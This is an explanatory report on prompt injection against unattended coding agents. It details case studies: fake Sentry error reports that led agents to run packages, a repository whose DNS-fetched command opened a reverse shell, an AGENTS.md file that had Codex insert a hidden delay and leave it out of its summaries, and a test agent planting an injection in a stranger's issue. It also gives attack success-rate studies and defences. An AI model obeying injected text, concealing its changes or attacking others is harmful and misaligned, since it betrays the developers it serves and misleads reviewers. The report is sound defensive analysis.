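# Running autonomous AI agents with developer permissions and signing certificates: the prompt-injection risk of unsupervised operation

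## What is an unattended coding agent, and what is prompt injection?

A coding agent is a language model that completes programming tasks by running in a loop with tools that read files, run commands and use the network. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent searches the project, edits the code and reruns the tests until they pass. An unattended agent runs with no person reviewing its actions before they take effect.

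Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. With coding agents it is nearly always indirect, meaning the text arrives in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page, a bug report or a file in somebody else's project. The developer may never see it. The agent works from the developer's account and can reach passwords, access tokens and sometimes the key that signs the company's software.

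### One pass through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's agent. The program around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a note on the current folder, and the developer's request. It converts this text into tokens, which are integers standing for pieces of text, and the model produces more tokens in reply. Translated back into text, the reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies without a tool call, which may be after hundreds of calls.

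In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a developer asks the model to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first requests a test run, which shows three failures. It then reads the code and the tests, edits the code, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. The first step depends only on the developer's request, but every later step also depends on text the agent found along the way.

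The model by itself can only produce text. An ordinary program that the developer started runs the commands, so the operating system treats them like anything else the developer does. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* likewise defines this class of agent as having the same access and permissions as the signed-in user. Nobody has to give the agent a login key, because the key is in a file that the developer's account can read. A cloud tool that is already logged in also stays logged in when the agent calls it.

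A sandbox, meaning limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on a process, can restrict what an agent is able to do, though sometimes less than a user might assume. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool. Tools from MCP servers, the helper programs that connect an agent to outside services and data, must enforce their own limits. Claude Code's manual mode enforces the boundary around the project folder with a permission prompt, which asks a person for approval. Anthropic warns that an approved command can still write anywhere the user's account can.

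In Codex, each message in the prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), and tool output enters as a separate type of item. But the model receives all of it as one sequence. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes everything as getting "glued together" before it reaches the model, which then cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that a language model has no separate way of handling instructions and data and only predicts the next token. Role labels can make the model more likely to ignore a command buried in a file, but they cannot guarantee that it will.

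When a session grows longer than the model can take in at once, the program replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic cautions that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. An agent that runs for several hours could therefore lose a developer's instruction to leave the release branch alone.

### What counts as prompt injection, and what does not

David C illustrates indirect prompt injection with a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV instructing the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

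The victim of a prompt injection is a user who has asked for something ordinary. This differs from what Willison calls jailbreaking, where the user is the attacker and talks a chatbot out of its restrictions, for example to get a recipe for a weapon. He complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor that doesn't concern them.

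Ordinary malware is code that follows a fixed script, so it may fail in an unexpected environment. Injected text doesn't need to contain any code. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that neutral wording, phrased like a project requirement, can be enough to direct an agent, which then works out the details itself. In one of the paper's tests, an injected instruction told an assistant to find cloud credentials. The assistant began by scanning the entire disk, found this inefficient and narrowed the search to the user's home folder.

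The two can occur together in one attack. At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, NVIDIA's researchers presented an attack on a repository (a shared store of code) that they had set up for the purpose. The coding agent Cursor refused to act on a bug report that asked it to download and run remote code. The researchers then submitted a proposed change that added a malicious package to the project. When asked to review open proposals, Cursor installed the package to test the change, and the installation ran the researchers' code. The attack needed very little persuasion because it relied on conventional malware and on a step that a hasty human reviewer might also have taken.

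An agent can do damage by mistake, without any attacker involved. For example, it may delete the wrong folder because it misread the task. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) notes that Microsoft's Bing Chat produced unsettling replies shortly after its launch without any adversarial prompting. The damage from a mistake and from an injection can look identical in a log. But the damage from a mistake is accidental, while an attacker picks the most damaging action available and can keep rewording the injected text until it works. Limiting what the agent can reach helps in both cases, but making the model more careful about its task helps mainly with mistakes.

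### How the problem got its name

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. He asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the directions and print a taunt instead. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when he warned it in the prompt that the text might contain such tricks. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command.

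Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which programmers prevent by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. He wished for a model that would accept instructions and data in the same way. In April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models. David C now considers the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect a complete fix. He thinks there is a good chance that none will come.

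In Goodside's experiments, the attacker was the person typing the prompt. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that the attacker could be someone other than the user, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They showed that text on a web page, even text invisible to a human reader, could steer Bing Chat when a user had the page open beside it. They also noted that an attacker could plant instructions for a code-completion tool in code that a programmer imports from a public repository. They likened processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code and warned that autonomy would amplify the risk, a warning that fits present coding agents fairly well. Their demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible on the systems of early 2023, but did not measure how often they would succeed.

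### The confused deputy

Long before language models, security engineers called a related failure the "confused deputy". *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given the company's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it proceed, and the debugging output destroyed the billing records.

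The compiler had permission to write to that file, but the user did not. Hardy blamed the problem on the compiler having authority from two sources, its installers and its user, with no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a single object that identifies a file and grants access to it. Users would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and they could pass only capabilities they already held.

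The comparison fits a hijacked agent, one that is carrying out an attacker's instructions with its user's permissions, in the most important respect. A stranger who writes a bug report cannot read the developer's private code or publish a release, but the agent can do both, and text in the report gets it to use those permissions for the stranger. The operating system treats the agent's actions as authorized.

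The comparison with Hardy's compiler fails when it comes to the fix. The compiler could be misled only through the file name, so a programmer could find the line that opened the file and make it specify whose authority it was using. A coding agent has no equivalent line, because the developer's text and a stranger's sit in the same stream of tokens, and the resulting command carries no reliable mark of which one prompted it. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", whose risk developers can reduce but not remove. An attacker also has more control than Tymshare's user, who could choose only a file name, because an injection can set an entire task.

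Hardy's remedy still has some use outside the model. In the cloud version of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the agent's environment holds only a limited, purpose-made credential. A separate program checks that the agent is sending code to the permitted branch of the project before attaching the real access token for GitHub, the service that hosts the code. The model is still as easy to confuse, but it has less authority to misuse. A stricter rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. This would make a coding agent much less useful, because an agent that reads public bug reports would lose the right to run commands on the developer's machine, which is the main reason for using it.

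### The lethal trifecta, and harm without it

An agent is open to data theft if it has all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to get the data out. His example is a GitHub tool that combined all three. It could read bug reports from the public, open private repositories, and create proposed changes that exposed the private data.

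Coding tools easily meet the test. Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, relays an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated against Google's Antigravity. A web page disguised as an integration guide contained instructions in one-pixel type, which got the tool to collect credentials and code from the workspace and send them out by opening a malicious site in a browser. Blocking every route for leaking data is difficult because loading an image from the web can be enough to send out a secret.

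An agent can also do harm without leaking any secrets, for example by deleting a production database or publishing a corrupted version of a program. Anthropic notes that Claude Code can rewind file edits but cannot undo actions on remote systems. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* partly covers such harms by widening the third part of the test to "change state or communicate externally", and it advises that an agent have no more than two of the three properties in one session. Much still depends on what counts as a sensitive system. An agent that reads untrusted text is fairly harmless if it can write only to a scratch folder, but not if it can write to a folder from which colleagues later build their software, even if it never sees private data.

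### What the agent can reach, and where it runs

A credential is a secret or logged-in session that lets its holder act under someone's identity, such as an access token, an SSH key for logging in to other machines, or a cloud login. An agent can misuse a credential by copying it off the machine where it is stored or by using it there.

Code signing attaches a digital signature to software, so a computer can check who published it and whether anyone has altered it since. The publisher makes the signature with a private key, and a code-signing certificate from a trusted authority ties that key to the publisher's name. Anyone who can use the key can sign any program in the publisher's name, including a malicious one.

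How much of this the agent can reach depends on where it runs. Anthropic states that the loop is the same in a terminal, a chat application or an automated build, and that only where it runs and how a person interacts with it change.

The most familiar setting for an unattended agent is a developer's laptop, left running while its owner is at lunch or asleep. The laptop tends to hold everything the developer has accumulated, from old SSH keys to open browser sessions, and for a small publisher perhaps the signing key as well. An agent can also run without human approval while the developer is at the screen. From version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal start by default in a mode where an approval classifier, a model that takes the developer's place, reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky.

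A rented development machine is a server or container in somebody else's data centre. NVIDIA gives the example of Cursor's background agents, which run in containers on Cursor's own cloud infrastructure. It recommends a separate virtual machine with limited network access for any agent that must work without oversight. A rented machine does not hold the developer's personal files unless someone copies them there. But if the developer signs it in to the same code-hosting and cloud accounts as their laptop, much of the risk remains.

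An agent can also run on a CI (continuous integration) runner, a server that automatically builds, tests or publishes software when a repository changes. A script starts the agent in headless mode, with no screen on which it could ask a person questions. Illinois Institute of Technology's *Claude Code*, a usage guide, gives such runs as a reason for switching off permission prompts, since no human is present to click. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's check on whether the user trusts a folder is also disabled in non-interactive runs, with one narrow exception. A runner usually has few personal files on it, but one that publishes releases may need a publishing token and access to the signing key.

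## How does an attacker's text reach the agent?

A coding agent reads a lot of text during a task, much of it written by strangers. Attacker-controlled content is any material the agent reads whose wording an outsider can choose. Anyone with an internet connection can supply some of this content, but some reaches the agent only if the developer opens the attacker's project or installs the attacker's package. An attacker usually has to change the project itself to put text in an instruction file, which is a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that an agent treats as guidance from its user.

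| Route | What the attacker needs | Why the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Public issues and pull requests | An account on the code-hosting site | To fix a reported bug or review a proposed change |
| Web pages | A website, or a page that accepts comments | To look up documentation or an unfamiliar error |
| Results from MCP servers | Often only a way to submit data to the service behind the server | To fetch error reports, tickets or logs |
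| Cloned repositories | A public repository and a developer willing to open it | To learn how the project works before changing it |
| Package documentation and error messages | A package that the project installs | To use the package, or to recover when it fails |
| Instruction files | An accepted change to the project, or a program running in its folder | To pick up the project's conventions at the start |

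An attack can combine several of these routes. For example, a stranger's pull request may contain an instruction file, or an installed package may write one.

### Text that anyone can submit

Anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change) on a public repository. Maintainers have good reason to let an agent read both, since sorting them takes time and a script can start the agent whenever a new one arrives.

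*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security, a firm that builds AI agents for penetration testing, used pull requests to attack three vendors' own repositories. The pull request's description contains what looks like a bug report. A bot reads it before any person does, takes a few shell commands from it, gets them approved and posts the output in the discussion. Meged obtained secrets from Anthropic's pipeline this way. Anthropic patched each finding, but he kept getting through, and his last method needed no outbound connection to an attacker. In Google's Gemini CLI, a restriction that the operator had configured did not take effect when the command ran. Google gave the flaw the highest possible severity score in its advisory.

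Meged argues that prompt injection was only the delivery mechanism, and that the real vulnerabilities were in how the program around the model approved commands and published their output. He has a point, because a misleading bug report does little harm if the program never runs a command because of it. However, an agent that ran no commands would be of little use.

In July 2026, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing opened an issue on a stranger's public project. The issue contained a hidden prompt injection aimed at the developer's Claude Code. A student found it while investigating another of the agent's contributions, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for hosting code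 and tracking work, can also lead an agent to sensitive data that the developer has permission to see. The attack on the coding tool Cline, covered later, began with an issue title.

A web page requires even less access, because the attacker needs no account on any service the developer uses. PromptArmor's attack on Google's Antigravity, described earlier, relied on a page disguised as an integration guide. The hard part is getting the agent to visit the page. An attacker targeting a particular company has to guess what its agents will look up, or persuade a developer to paste in the link. An attacker with no particular target can write a page about a common error and wait for an agent to find it.

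A malicious MCP server can return whatever its operator likes, but the developer must first choose to connect it. Text from strangers can also reach the agent through a legitimate server, if they have submitted it to the service behind that server. Tenet Security exploited this weakness.

### Tenet Security's false error reports

The Sentry service collects crash reports from websites and apps. A visitor's browser can send a report only if the site's code contains the project's reporting address, which Sentry calls a DSN (Data Source Name). Sentry describes this address as safe to publish because it lets people submit reports but not read them. False reports were mostly a nuisance when only people read them.

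Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes what can happen when an agent reads it instead:

1. The attacker copies the DSN from the source code of a public website.
2. The attacker sends Sentry a false error. Sentry asks for no login, and the sender chooses the wording of the message and of several other fields.
3. The false error contains headings, code blocks and a section called "Resolution", laid out so that Sentry's MCP server will return something that looks like Sentry's own advice.
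4. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues, and the agent fetches the false error along with the genuine ones.
5. The agent runs the command in the "Resolution" section. This downloads a package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, and runs it with the developer's permissions.

Tenet's test package only checked what it could reach, including cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories. A malicious package could have sent these to the attacker. The attacker never contacts the developer or breaks into Sentry.

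According to Tenet's researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the flaw is that Sentry accepts anything from anyone with the DSN, and its MCP server then returns it to agents as trusted output. Tenet told Sentry on 3 June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific string. An attacker could presumably avoid that filter by changing the wording.

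Tenet claims an 85% success rate and 2,388 exposed organizations, but both numbers need careful interpretation. The 2,388 are organizations with a usable reporting address, not victims. According to HEAL Security, Tenet found them by inspecting websites' JavaScript, analysing the scripts that load Sentry's code, searching published code, and querying Censys, an index of machines on the internet. Seventy-one of them are in the Tranco list of the million most popular websites. Tenet could not tell from these searches whether an organization had connected a coding agent to Sentry, or whether that agent could run commands.

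Two sources disagree about which agents the 85% covers. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives it as the rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026), a less reliable account, gives it as the rate for Claude Code alone. Neither states the number of attempts, so the figure can't be compared with the controlled measurements in the next section.

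Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 organizations acted on Tenet's false errors and ran its test package, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. Tenet calls this "controlled testing", but "controlled" seems to refer to the package rather than to a laboratory. If so, working agents at ordinary companies acted on the false errors, which is stronger evidence than a demonstration on the researchers' own machines. The success rate is unknown because these accounts do not say how many organizations received a false error. Dividing 100 by 2,388 would be a mistake, as nothing indicates that Tenet sent one to all 2,388. Tenet also sells security for AI agents, and the press coverage repeats its figures without any independent test.

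Tenet told the agents, in their standing instructions, to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the command. Barak Sternberg, one of the researchers, suggested in an interview with TechSpective (2026) that once an agent sees what looks like a real problem, it treats the fix as the conclusion of its own investigation and so never applies the warning about outside data. This is conjecture about what happens inside the model, but it fits the attack's design, which offers a way to complete the developer's request instead of trying to cancel it.

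Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that Tenet extended the attack to two more services in August 2026. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, keeps a word-for-word log of the requests its firewall blocks, so an attacker can put text in the log just by sending a request that the firewall will block. When an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads the attacker's text. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent then changed the company's DNS records, which direct its web traffic and email, and reported the matter as resolved. Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code.

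The other service was Datadog, a monitoring product whose reporting keys also sit in public website code. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys. Tenet claims that half of the Fortune 500 is vulnerable, but the claim seems to be based on how many of those companies use Cloudflare (42%) or Datadog (48%). A company that uses either product is vulnerable only if it also has an agent that reads the logs and has permission to act on them.

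Tenet found a further weakness in Sentry's own AI system, Seer. Seer read the false report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion, and the coding agent trusted Seer. A rule against trusting raw error reports would help little here, because the agent receives the attacker's fix from a system that appears reliable.

### Repositories, packages and error messages

To use a cloned repository, the attacker must persuade a person to open it. This is not especially difficult, because developers routinely download unfamiliar projects. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) gives take-home interview exercises and vendors' sample applications as plausible pretexts. In the Contagious Interview campaign, which Microsoft described, fake recruiters got developers to clone and trust malicious projects. Once a developer asks an agent to get such a project running, the agent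 is likely to read its setup notes.

A package is reusable software that a project installs, usually from a public registry. To control a package's documentation or error messages, an attacker must publish a package that developers will choose or take over one they already use. The agent reads the documentation to learn how to call the package, and it reads error messages in the output of commands it runs. It could not fix a failing test without reading those messages, so this route is about as hard to block as any.

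In June 2026, Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN), which runs a bug bounty programme for AI systems, published a demonstration that combines a repository, a package and an error message. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes how a developer gives Claude Code a link to a repository and asks it to get the project running. The agent reads the setup notes, installs the required packages and tries to use the program, which stops with an error because nobody has initialized it. The error message includes the command to initialize the program, and the agent runs that command.

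This starts a script in the repository that appears to prepare a cloud service. The script looks up a configuration value in DNS, the internet's directory of names, and executes whatever text comes back. The attacker controls that DNS entry and has stored an encoded command in it. The command opens a connection from the developer's machine to the attacker's server, which gives the attacker a command line on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. The developer sees two bland status messages.

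The hostile command never appears in the repository, and the attacker can replace it at any time by editing the DNS entry. But the script is in the repository, and it contains a line that executes text from somebody else's server. A careful reviewer would find that line suspicious whatever the text was, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far in concluding that no scanner or human reviewer would catch the attack. Their claim that the agent never evaluated the final command is better supported. The agent approved an initialization step, two layers removed from the command that eventually ran.

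The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. Hall and Engelbrecht do not report the number of attempts, the version of Claude Code or the permission settings. The attack may also be only partly prompt injection, because the setup notes do not try to change the agent's task, and a developer who followed them by hand would have let in the same intruder. That developer could have inspected the script before running it, though a hurried one might not have, whereas no person inspects it when the agent runs unattended.

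### Instruction files and the NVIDIA demonstration

A project's maintainers normally write its instruction files, which hold coding conventions and notes on how the parts fit together. But an outsider can publish a repository that contains one or get a pull request accepted that adds one, and a program running in the project folder can also write one. Similarly, Meged found that when the stages of an automated job share a workspace, Codex can treat what an earlier stage left there as trusted context, Help Net Security reports.

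NVIDIA's security researchers built an attack in which an installed package writes the AGENTS.md file. Their example in *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* is a tiny Go program that prints "Hello, World!" using a library they had made malicious. The developer asks Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI". Codex starts the task in a fresh, isolated environment with the agent's internet access switched off.

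When Codex builds the project, the library's code runs and checks for a setting that exists only in Codex environments, so the attack doesn't run on an ordinary developer's machine. If the setting is present, the code writes an AGENTS.md file which states that its instructions take priority over anything the developer asks for. The file instructs the agent to ignore the request, insert a five-minute delay at the start of the program, and leave the delay out of its summaries. Codex follows these instructions. It also adds a comment to the code asking any AI system that summarizes the pull request not to mention the delay. Under the instructions, the pull request should still describe the change of greeting.

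OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack adds no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency (a package a project relies on). This reply comes from a machine-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, so OpenAI's exact wording is uncertain. NVIDIA agrees with the premise that the attacker already had code running in the build environment.

OpenAI is right about the delay. The library was part of the finished program, so it could have paused for five minutes every time the program ran, without an agent's help. It could also have read any secrets in the build environment or edited the source files there. A reviewer who read the changed lines would have seen the delay and the strange comment next to it.

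But the attacker does gain some things from the agent. Without internet access, the library could not send anything out of the environment by itself, but Codex could produce a pull request, and anything it wrote there would leave the environment as the developer's own work. The library might have achieved part of this by editing source files that Codex then included in the pull request, but Codex might have noticed the edits or described them honestly, whereas the instruction file tells Codex to help with the concealment.

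The agent also places the harmful change in the project's own code, where it stays after the developer removes the library. This would matter most for a package used only in testing, which isn't part of the finished product and so has no other way to affect customers. And the attacker doesn't have to know the project in advance, because an agent can work out how to apply a general instruction to the code in front of it, while a library can do only what its author programmed.

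These gains matter more when the agent can do more than the library. On a laptop with no sandbox, the library runs as the developer and can already reach nearly everything the agent can, so OpenAI's reply is fairly convincing. The reply is weaker, and NVIDIA's attack more useful, where a team has isolated its builds. The Codex sandbox does not restrict MCP tools, so a library confined by it could in principle write an instruction file that gets the agent to call an MCP tool.

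### Hostile configuration is a different problem

A repository can also contain settings for the program around the model, which applies them without involving the model. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, shows how an attacker can use such settings to run code. One small file in the malicious repository defines an MCP server, which can be any program, and another approves that server in advance. The developer clones the repository, starts Claude Code and presses Enter at the prompt asking whether they trust the folder. The server starts immediately, outside any sandbox and with the developer's full permissions. It can read SSH keys, cloud credentials and the source code of other projects before the model has done any reasoning.

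Adversa AI confirmed the same behaviour in Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Like Claude Code, all three offer trust as the default answer. Gemini CLI lists the MCP servers that are about to start and Cursor CLI gives a general warning about them, but Copilot CLI and Claude Code don't mention them. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog included a warning and an option to trust the folder while leaving its MCP servers off.

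Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. In its view, a user who trusts a folder consents to all of the project's configuration, so code that runs afterward does not breach any boundary. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may set the boundary there, but argues that the dialog doesn't give users enough information to consent. Adversa AI's argument is stronger, because asking whether a project is trustworthy sounds like asking about the code inside it, and few people would guess that pressing Enter starts a program with access to everything else on the machine.

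On a CI runner the dialog never appears, and Anthropic's official GitHub Action for Claude Code enables a project's MCP servers automatically. An attacker therefore only needs to supply the file that defines the server, which a stranger can do if the workflow runs on pull requests from strangers. Adversa AI tested this on its own repository, and within seconds the runner sent out its environment variables, including a secret the researchers had planted. On a runner that publishes software, the same method could reach deployment keys and signing certificates.

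TrustFall is code execution through configuration rather than prompt injection, because it doesn't depend on the model following any injected text. It would work equally well against a model that never followed a stranger's instructions. Tenet's false error reports would fail against such a model, and so would NVIDIA's AGENTS.md file, provided the model could tell who had written it. 0DIN's attack is a borderline case, because the developer did ask the agent to get the project running and the setup step looked like part of that job.

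A model that is more resistant to prompt injection cannot stop a program that starts before the model is involved. Reviewing only the best-known settings does not prevent this either. Codex now requires separate approval for hooks, which are commands that a project sets to run at fixed points in a session. In August 2026, Datadog Security Labs got around this by defining an MCP server instead, which started as soon as the user trusted the project. In Claude Code, the researchers changed the list of folders that the computer searches for programs. When Claude Code made its routine startup checks with Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, it ran a program of the same name from the malicious repository. Neither method needed a response from the model. Datadog Security Labs observed this in Codex CLI 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185 on a Mac, and later versions may behave differently.

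Some attacks need both hostile configuration and a misled model. Adversa AI points to a Claude Code setting that lets a repository approve particular tool calls in advance, which removes the permission prompt that might otherwise stop an attack. The setting has no effect until the model makes one of those calls, so an attacker might pair it with injected text that leads the model to make one.

An attacker who can put an AGENTS.md file in a repository can usually add a settings file too. If the tool accepts those settings, the settings file is the more reliable attack, because the program it specifies starts every time, while injected text works only when the model follows it. But injected text can reach the agent through more sources, such as bug reports, error logs and web pages, which can contain instructions even though they can't change the agent's settings.

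## How often do agents obey injected instructions?

How often a model follows injected text varies widely from test to test. Researchers report it as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Published rates for a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, range from 0% to 78.6%.

### What the rate depends on

Both of those figures come from the model's system card, the developer's published report on its safety tests. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Attackers who could try 200 times succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The program around the model and the number of tries can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

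How often agents obey also depends on the attacker's goal, since an instruction to list some files looks more like ordinary work than an instruction to send out a password. Some defences that stop nearly every attack from a fixed list fail almost completely against an attacker who can revise the text after seeing how the defence responds.

Studies also differ in what they count. *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao et al., 2025) ran each of its attacks 15 times on three platforms that connect models to MCP servers. Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 33.3% of runs on Claude Desktop with Opus 4.5, in 26.7% on Cursor, and in none on OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 did not refuse any of these attacks either. The paper classes attempts that end in neither success nor refusal as technical failures, caused for example by a missing file. The 0% is therefore not evidence that GPT-4.1 would resist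 an attack that ran properly.

### "Your AI, My Shell"

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how often two popular coding tools would run an attacker's commands on a developer's machine. They put every injection in a coding rule file, an instruction file that developers share online. They took five of these files from a popular public collection and paired each with a well-known open-source project.

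The attacks came from Atomic Red Team, an open library of small tests that companies use to check whether their monitoring would detect an intruder. Each test corresponds to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers took the plain-English description of each test, removed words such as "adversary" and "exfiltration", and placed the result in a template that presented it as a necessary step before the developer's own task. The resulting 314 injections covered 70 techniques, and most described a goal without giving the command to achieve it.

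For each test, a script opened the editor, loaded the project and the rule file, and asked the agent to reorganize the code according to the rules. It then recorded the agent's commands for up to three minutes. The researchers used Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102, and set both to run commands without asking for approval. They ran each test once.

A program compared the agent's commands with the expected ones and counted the attack as successful if they matched closely enough. Two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found 99.1% of them correct. They also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had completed everything the attacker wanted, so the published rates include some partial successes.

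The researchers compared editors and models on the TypeScript project. Cursor was most vulnerable when it chose the model automatically: attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time. With Claude Sonnet 4 the rate in Cursor was 69.1%, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 76.8% (73.9% in the paper's breakdown of outcomes). In Copilot the rate was 52.2% with Claude and 41.1% with Gemini. Gemini was more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot, so a ranking of models from one editor may not hold in another.

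The researchers broke the results down by type of harm for Cursor with automatic model choice. Cursor's overall rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects.

| Attacker's aim | Injections | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into a system | 3 | 93.3% |
| Exploring the machine | 56 | 91.1% |
| Destroying data or disrupting work | 20 | 83.0% |
| Communicating with the attacker's server | 17 | 80.0% |
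| Gathering data | 20 | 77.0% |
| Running malicious code | 30 | 75.3% |
| Gaining higher permissions | 38 | 71.5% |
| Stealing credentials | 39 | 68.2% |
| Avoiding detection | 113 | 67.6% |
| Keeping access for later | 37 | 62.7% |
| Sending data out | 9 | 55.6% |

Some injections belong to more than one category, so the middle column adds up to more than 314. The top and bottom rows are based on very few injections, but the high rate for exploring the machine is based on 56. Coding agents routinely search folders and check settings, which may be why they rarely refused to do so for an attacker.

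The researchers then took 20 injections from the data-gathering category and varied the wording. When they changed the developer's request, 15 to 19 of the 20 still succeeded each time. The framing around the injected instruction mattered much more. Of two versions that left out part of the original framing, one never succeeded and the other succeeded once, while a third version succeeded 19 times. An attack success rate therefore depends on the wording of the attack as well as on the agent, and a test that used one of the weaker framings would have made Cursor look almost immune.

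When an attack failed, the agent had usually run no commands at all or only ordinary ones. In fewer than 3% of tests, it started the attacker's task but did not finish it. The researchers also tested a version of the attack for agents that cannot run terminal commands directly. This injection told the agent to write the harmful command into the project's source code, where it would take effect when a developer ran the program. The agent produced a file containing the malicious pattern in 88.2% of 314 tests, a figure that measures only whether it wrote the file.

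These rates are out of date. The researchers chose the models in May 2025, and both editors have changed since. Liu and colleagues repeat the overall range of 41% to 84% in their 2026 article, but it comes from the same earlier versions.

Some of the test conditions also favoured the attacker. A rule file is an unusually good place for an injection because the agent is supposed to follow it, and the researchers had switched off approval. Other conditions limited the attacks, which used plain language, were not adapted to the target, and had one try each. The study is valuable because academic researchers with no defence to sell tested real products and published their method. However, a developer can't use it to estimate how often a current agent would obey a false error report.

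### How training and filters lower the rate

A developer can train a model to resist injection by giving it many examples that combine a user's task with outside text containing an instruction. Training rewards the model for finishing the user's task and ignoring the instruction in the outside text. In a method called StruQ, the program also puts the task and the outside data in separately marked fields, and the model learns to take instructions only from the task field. With another method, Meta SecAlign, attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools such as email and a calendar.

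A filter is a separate model, usually a small one, trained on harmless text and known attacks. It checks text before the agent reads it and blocks anything it classifies as an injection. A company can add one without changing the main model, and it will catch old injections that attackers copy from the internet.

Both methods depend on recognizing attacks, which is hard in software projects because setup notes and error messages consist largely of instructions to run commands. A filter that blocked all such text would also block much of what the agent needs, while a more lenient filter could miss an attack written like a setup note. A trained model has a similar problem, because it should follow some of the instructions it finds in a project.

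A third approach changes only the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so the model still acts on it. These methods require few extra resources, and they reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's own list of attacks to as low as 1%.

### Why adaptive attackers do better

A fixed test replays attacks written before the defence existed, while in an adaptive test the attacker sees how the defence responds and keeps revising the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran adaptive tests on 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

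In each of their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes texts, measures how close they came to succeeding, and produces new ones from the most promising. In one version, the attacking model had 32 sessions of five tries each for every test case, and it learned from the results. The researchers also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand.

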